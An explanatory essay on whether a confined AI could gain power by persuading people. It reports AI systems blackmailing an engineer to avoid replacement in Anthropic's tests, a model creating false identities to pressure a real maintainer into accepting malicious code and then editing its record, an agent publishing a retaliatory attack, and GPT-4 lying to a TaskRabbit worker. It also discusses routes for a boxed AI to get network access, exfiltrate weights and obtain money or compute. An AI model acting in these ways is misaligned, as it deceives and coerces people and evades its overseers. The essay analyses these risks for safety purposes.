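Stuart Armstrong proposed a threat that doesn't require the AI to be released or to have an audience in his short post *The AI in a box boxes you*. The post is dated 2 February 2010 and has 391 comments on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong.

In Armstrong's thought experiment, the AI tells its guard that it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of the guard inside itself. It will start each copy in the situation the guard was in five minutes ago and repeat the guard's experiences since then. If a copy refuses to release the AI, the AI will torture that copy for a thousand years of subjective time. The AI then asks how sure the guard is of being outside the box.

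The question is meant to turn a threat against other people into a threat against the guard. If there are a million copies of the guard, and the guard thinks they are equally likely to be the original or any one of the copies, their chance of being the original is one in 1,000,001. A purely selfish guard who accepts all this would seem to have an overwhelming reason to release the AI.

One reply is that the AI couldn't make the copies. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, so recording even one bit about each would take 10¹⁴ bits. A guard who typed 10,000 letters a day for ten years would give the AI about 37 million bits, at one bit per letter, which is less than a millionth of the total. The AI wouldn't need all 10¹⁴ bits from the guard, because much of a brain's structure is common to everybody. But it would have to invent most of what makes this guard different from other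 people, so it would end up with somebody who types like the guard rather than a copy of the guard.

This doesn't completely answer the AI's question, because a crude copy with invented memories might also feel sure of being the original, and everything it "knows" about brains could be part of the simulation. But a guard who doubts that much has no reason to trust the AI's account either. The AI might be lying about what it does to copies that refuse, or it might torture the ones that agree.

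The threat to torture simulated copies of the guard also has a credibility problem. Only the real guard can release the AI, and once the guard has refused, torturing the copies uses computing power and gains the AI nothing. The AI could claim to have committed itself in advance to carrying out the threat, but the guard has no way to check that commitment.

Decision theorists, who study which choices are rational, have another reply. If the copies are accurate, they choose as the guard chooses, so an AI that could make them could also find out beforehand whether this guard gives in to such threats. If the guard never does, the AI learns that the threat would fail and has no reason to make it. A guard is therefore better off being someone who refuses, even though refusing looks terrible once the AI has made the threat. The weakness of this reply is that a guard may sincerely resolve to refuse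 and then be too frightened to do it.

The threat can also work on an unselfish guard who is sure of being the original. If the copies would really suffer, the AI has millions of hostages. But freeing a system willing to torture millions of people would let it do so on a much larger scale, and the guard can end the threat by cutting the power. At Vinge's speed ratio of a million to one, a thousand years of subjective time takes almost nine hours outside. The AI would need to run far faster than that, with millions of copies at once, to do most of the harm before anyone reached the switch.

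### Blackmail in Anthropic's tests

No AI is known to have made Armstrong's threat, but researchers have seen models attempt ordinary blackmail, at least in fictional scenarios. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described a test in which the model had access to a company's emails. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*, the emails implied that another AI would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

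Anthropic then ran similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers. The leading models chose blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs, according to VentureBeat. Some models also helped with corporate espionage. Fortune (2025) reports that the models would normally refuse harmful requests but sometimes chose harmful actions when they could not otherwise meet their goals.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* explains that the researchers deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, and that models preferred ethical options when they had any. The researchers also placed the affair and the replacement side by side in a small set of emails, which made the connection hard to miss. At the time, Anthropic knew of no case in which a model had behaved like this in real use. The 96% rate comes from a situation built to produce blackmail, so it would be a mistake to expect anything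 like it in an ordinary office.

It is unclear whether the models took the scenario to be real. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was a test, the model blackmailed the employee in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This suggests that the model was not simply acting out a story it recognised as fiction, although a model's stated belief may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

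In the tests, the models found the secret in records they had been given to do their job, just as an AI in the locked room might find the guard's name in the maintenance logs. They noticed its value without anyone pointing it out. But unlike a confined AI, they could send email, so they could reveal the secret to other people. The tests ended at the threat and the engineer was fictional, so nobody learned how often a real one would have given in.

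Anthropic has since reported that newer Claude models rarely or never blackmail anyone in this test. Part of the improvement may come from models recognising the test, which is now famous and presumably appears in their training text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from the company's broader behavioural audits, in which an automated investigator examines a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the investigator found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody outside the company can tell how well a clean result in a blackmail test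 predicts behaviour in real use.

### Pressure on a real maintainer

In July 2026, an AI tried to manipulate people who were not part of any test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well seven models could attack computer networks. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small test network AISI had built. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

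After failing to get the data by the permitted routes, Claude Mythos 5 noticed that a machine on the network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It looked for a project that it believed the machine downloaded software from, according to Constantin (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to their code. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged it in public, it told them "I don't think your warning is fair", edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and considered starting again under a new name.

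The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it safely in an isolated environment. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. Its investigation found no resulting harm, but it found that one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and files for them to reuse. Later agents found and used these.

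AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. Constantin quotes Anthropic's verdict that the episode was "a serious failure of alignment".

No bribe or threat appears in these accounts. The false identities worked, or would have worked, by making it look as though several independent people agreed. An AI that can send email or post messages can do this, but one confined to a single screen can't, because its guard knows who is typing. Nobody had instructed the AI in these accounts to deceive anyone. According to AISI, it was trying to finish its task. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions had led it to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge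 within the rules, but in others it behaved this way even though it had what it needed.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduced a longer study of why the model had gone ahead. During the attack, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated characters. To test whether it would have stopped if it had known the targets were real people, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode with simulated responses instead of the real internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its work so far, saying or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, the model mostly agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run they observed, even with all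 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

So a guard could ask a model whether it would be wrong to deceive someone, get the right answer, and learn very little about what the model will do during a difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's thinking a form of "motivated reasoning". For instance, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on.

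The same study also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low rates for the Claude models released after Mythos 5 are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have thought it wasn't attacking anyone. The models also held back for different reasons. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because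 of practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5's rate of zero doesn't mean that it objected to the attack.

### A published attack

An AI agent had already publicly attacked another software maintainer after a refusal. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in Python. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun, and the agent then wrote and published an article attacking him personally. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the article as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

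According to The Shamblog, the agent's operator came forward anonymously a little later, told Shambaugh that the agent was a social experiment, and apologised. The operator denied commissioning the article or reading it before the agent published it, according to The Decoder. Because the operator is anonymous, outsiders have only this person's word for how much the agent did by itself.

If the account is true, the case weakens the assumption that an AI has no reason to punish someone who has already refused. That assumption holds for a system that weighs the consequences of each action, but language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who retaliate when they have nothing to gain, and an agent can produce an article with very little effort. A guard who knows that a system sometimes retaliates pointlessly has more reason to fear its threats than a guard who thinks it perfectly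 rational. As far as Shambaugh's account goes, this agent made no threat beforehand, so its attack could influence him only afterward. It might also influence other maintainers who read about it and have to decide whether to reject an agent's code.

Like Mythos 5, the agent had access to the open internet. A confined AI could write the same article, but only its guard would see it.

### Hiring people

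The best-known case of an AI using a paid worker comes from tests of GPT-4 that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran for OpenAI before the model's release in March 2023. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and it dealt with a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a visual impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

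A researcher operated the website for the model and gave it some help, and the model had no money of its own, although people often tell this story as though the model had arranged everything by itself. The only part it did unaided was inventing a plausible excuse at the right moment. The model made no threat, and the payment wasn't a bribe, because the worker received an ordinary fee for an ordinary job and had no duty to refuse it.

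By 2026, AI agents could hire people without a researcher's help. RentAHuman, a website launched that February, lets agents advertise and pay for in-person tasks, such as collecting a parcel or inspecting a building. Early on, many more people offered to work than there were jobs, and some of the jobs were publicity for AI companies. This evidence is limited, but it shows that plenty of people will knowingly take paid instructions from a machine.

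Services like these also remove the credibility problem for ordinary work, because a company can hold the AI's money until the job is done. In the terms used for bribes, *p* rises from a few per cent to nearly 100%, so a few pounds can achieve what a promise of £10 million could not. But the arrangement works only for jobs that the company is willing to handle, and no respectable service will hold a payment to a guard for connecting a forbidden cable.

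A confined AI can't use such a service unless somebody gives it an account, some money and a way to send messages. A guard who did so might think of it as a small favour. The AI could then split a task into errands that each look innocent, and pay people who have never heard of the project and owe it no duty. Training guards to recognise a bribe wouldn't help, because nobody would be offering them one.

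## Could persuading people bring it weapons, money or computing power?

Premise 5 requires help that leads to real power, and a guard who opens an account for an AI may not have provided that. People could give an AI wider access, such as a network cable or another database; resources, mainly money and computing power; or weapons. One person can often provide wider access and sometimes resources, but usually can't provide weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

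### Access and a place to run

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call the actions open to an agent its "affordances". A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, has practically none, however intelligent they are. An AI on an isolated computer has a few, because it can influence its operators. An internet connection gives it far more. Bengio and colleagues point out that the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

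One guard can provide that connection with very little effort if there is a socket within reach. This may be the most valuable help, because the AI could then look for other people to persuade.

A guard might instead carry out a copy of the AI. An AI with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Sending that file over a connection limited to 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours, and at one megabit per second it would take about three months. Limiting the connection's speed therefore gives a project time to notice a theft over the network, but it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive.

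The copy also needs somewhere to run. A model of that size needs a server with eight or more specialised chips. If renting one costs $30 an hour, many guards could pay for a week (about $5,000) from their savings, but most couldn't pay for a year (about $260,000). Training a stronger successor takes tens of thousands of such chips for months, and no guard can order that without many other people finding out.

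An engineer at the AI's own developer could help the AI more than a rich guard elsewhere, because the developer already has the chips. If it has 100,000 and the engineer diverts 0.1% of them, the AI gets 100 chips, enough to run a dozen copies of itself. Colleagues might blame a loss that small on faulty equipment.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). North Korea denied it.

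AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) summarises Binance's report on the attack (the $8 billion is in Singapore dollars). In June, a Binance engineer downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. The engineer's team develops Binance's wallets, the software that stores and moves cryptocurrency. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned the engineer's role and who else was on the team.

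Another engineer at Binance was looking for a new job. In September, somebody posing as a project director at a non-existent company contacted the engineer through a recruitment site. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the hackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they ran a script that took 233 million units of a currency called XRP from five wallets in four minutes. They then took bitcoin and other currencies, making their last transfer nearly four hours after the first.

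The request looked like a normal part of applying for a job, and the engineer who took the coding test never agreed to help anyone steal. Ori Segal, who runs a company that sells software for spotting suspicious activity in video calls, told The Jerusalem Post that coding interviews involve downloading and running unfamiliar code (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). He recommends running such code only on a disposable virtual machine, an isolated simulated computer, which works even if the employee suspects nothing.

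Segal also noted that an employee who becomes suspicious has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting the problem means admitting to the job hunt. He had no information that this happened at Binance. A guard who has accepted a small favour from an AI would be in a similar position. Segal suggests promising in advance that nobody who reports such a mistake will be penalised for job hunting, and an AI project could make its guards a similar promise about favours.

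The theft also shows that once an employee has been deceived, few other people may be in a position to stop a great deal of money being stolen. Binance said in its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no sign that anyone had leaked the wallets' private keys, the secret numbers that authorise payments. The hackers apparently didn't need the keys, because they used a script with the right credentials to get past any human checks and have Binance's own signing system approve the withdrawals.

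The case is much weaker evidence about AI. People planned the theft and carried out the deception, and Segal says that none of the steps required an AI model. The hijacked tool belonged to the victim, and the public accounts don't explain exactly what it contributed. The hackers could invent a company, approach strangers, appear on video and put malware on other people's machines. An AI with internet access could attempt most of this, and Claude Mythos 5 had already invented false identities in July. But a confined AI with one screen would need a guard to give it wider access before it could attempt more than a small part of this.

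The hackers could also fail and try again. Binance said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If each of those was a comparable attempt, which is doubtful, the hackers succeeded once in 58 tries and still averaged over $100 million per try. The failed attempt in June also helped them choose their next targets. A confined AI whose guards shut it down after one failure couldn't work this way.

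Stealing money is easier than keeping and spending it. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. The FBI published the thieves' cryptocurrency addresses and asked the industry to block them. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI was watching the thieves convert the rest, mostly into Ethereum. At $30 an hour each, the remaining $3.45 billion would rent about 13,000 of the servers described above for a year. But companies with that many servers want to know who their customers are, and an order of that size from a stranger would attract attention.

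Ordinary banks move money more slowly, which helps the victim. In 2016, hackers sent instructions to move nearly $1 billion out of Bangladesh's central bank. Other banks stopped most of the payments, but the hackers kept about $81 million.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested that a superintelligence with internet access and hacking skills could get money from cryptocurrency wallets and use it to influence people. Binance's losses show that the sums are large enough for this. Already having the money would also remove much of a guard's doubt about whether the AI could pay a bribe.

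### Why one person rarely controls a weapon

A person can use or hand over any weapon they control alone, such as a pistol or a small drone. Armed forces designed the safeguards for the most destructive weapons assuming that some of their own people would be disloyal, deceived or mad.

The *two-person rule* forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. In an American missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at almost the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second launch centre must normally send its own command too. Many warheads also have coded locks, called permissive action links, and the people who look after the weapon don't hold the code. The order has to come down a chain of command, and each crew checks that it is genuine before acting on it. An AI that persuaded one launch officer would therefore still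 have to persuade the other and get the codes.

These safeguards sometimes fail. In August 2007, US Air Force crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours. Several layers of checks failed together, as they did at Clinton prison. But the Air Force never lost possession of the missiles, and a thief would still have had to get past the locks.

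A more important limit is that nuclear safeguards do very little to stop a president who has made a bad decision. Their designers wanted weapons that would never fire without a proper order and would always fire with one. In the United States, only the president can give that order, and no other official has to approve it. The locks and paired keys protect well against a rogue officer, but they are meant to let the president's order through.

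False information could also lead to a launch without anyone breaking a rule. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. His superiors might well not have retaliated even if he had reported an attack, but an AI that supplied the warnings would be in a much better position to cause a launch than one that had to persuade an officer to turn a key.

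Biological weapons depend less on large organisations. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, acted alone when he sent letters containing anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001. The letters killed five people. Ivins killed himself before any trial, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, one trusted insider was enough to carry out a small but deadly attack.

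### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They didn't count catastrophes that left some people alive to rebuild.

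They examined three threats:

| Threat | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, even with all 12,000 or so warheads | People are too numerous and too spread out |
| Engineered diseases | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Extreme global warming | Yes, but only with gases far more potent than carbon dioxide | Somebody would have to make hundreds of megatons of them without monitors stopping it |

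The standard is very hard to meet. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that it would be immensely hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would need all four of these things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough, and the ability to keep going without people.

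So persuasion is necessary on RAND's list but far from sufficient. It could help with some of the other requirements, since an AI might gain control of a chemical plant by persuading the people who run it. It couldn't help an AI survive after people are gone, because there would be nobody left to persuade. An AI that still needs people to repair power stations and make chips has a strong reason to keep them alive, but that wouldn't protect them from other ways it might use its power over them.

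The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI with control over people wouldn't need exotic technology. The AI could order some of them to kill the others, as human leaders have done in many genocides, or trick a small group into making weapons. It could also take as long as it liked.

This is a reasonable objection to RAND's choice of scenarios, but it assumes an AI that already controls people, and premise 5 is about how an AI would gain that control. RAND's conclusion doesn't settle premise 5 either, because an AI that ran a government or held a few cities hostage would have enormous power even if it could never wipe out humanity.

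### Fewer people to persuade

Bengio and colleagues accept that an AI would depend on people for physical work until robots are as dexterous and as common as people. But they argue that it might need to persuade only a few of them. In a government or company with a strong hierarchy, influencing the leaders is enough, because they can direct everyone below. Their example is a dictator who advances the AI's goals in exchange for technological or political advantages.

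How much an AI would gain by persuading a leader depends on what the leader orders. Suppose an order has to pass through four people, any of whom could block it. If each passes on a routine order 99% of the time, it gets through 96% of the time, but a shocking order that each passes on only half the time gets through about 6% of the time. In August 1991, the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup in Moscow, which collapsed within three days, partly because units they were counting on refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

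An AI would therefore gain most from persuading a leader to make decisions that look ordinary. Bengio and colleagues suggest examples such as building more data centres, regulating AI less, concentrating power further and speeding up progress in robotics. Human lobbyists already argue for some of these, so officials ordered to carry them out would have little reason to suspect an AI's influence.

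The AI would first have to reach the leader. A confined AI talks to a guard, who may be many levels below anyone with that kind of power. Leaders also have experience of people trying to use them, and advisers who would be happy to expose a rival. Bengio and colleagues recognise that each attempt at persuasion risks revealing part of the plan. They suggest that an AI could reduce this risk by first building trust, then nudging someone who is already hesitating between two options. For example, a minister who asked a trusted AI which of two candidates should run an agency wouldn't find it odd that the AI recommended one.

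### Power that people hand over

That minister consults the AI because it is useful, so manipulation may be unnecessary. The Sociable reports RAND's warning that AI could do considerable damage, short of extinction, if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. People might have good reasons to give an AI that access and let it make decisions.

Armed forces already use AI to help select targets. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage. Thousands of Google employees protested against their company's part in it, and Google let its contract lapse, but other companies carried on the work. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Maven was by then a system from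 the software company Palantir and reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude.

One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek reports that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

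Nothing in these accounts suggests that an AI wanted more power or deceived anyone to get it. Commanders used the system because it was fast. It helped people choose targets, and other people carried out the strikes. But an AI with bad aims in that role could affect who died without persuading any officer to break a rule.

Those who expect people to hand over more of this access can point to competition. Bengio and colleagues describe companies competing for profit and countries for military advantage, and both kinds of competition favour systems that act with less supervision. Vinge made a similar argument about rules in 1993. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that the systems of the time couldn't cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding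 their actions, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems. Of these, access is the easiest for people to supply, and they could do so even if the AI didn't improve.

The opposing view is that people can give an AI a job without giving it authority. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI companies have since argued publicly about giving AI much broader powers. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decisions to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

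Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured giving up human free will, Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). Axios stood by its story. Amodei said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

Recommending one military target is a task, like driving a car, but recommending a thousand in a day has a large influence on how a war is fought, which is closer to governing a country. Human approval leaves people in control of these decisions only if they have the time and information to refuse. At more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one person approving every strike would have had less than 90 seconds for each. Many people presumably shared the work, and planners may have checked some targets weeks earlier, so each target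 could have received much more time.

People can also take access back if they can still do the work themselves. A headquarters that has kept its human analysts can switch the system off for a week and keep fighting, though more slowly. Without them, it would have to weigh the risk of leaving the system on against the risk of losing the war. A commander could test in advance how well officers check the system's recommendations by inserting known errors and counting how many they catch.
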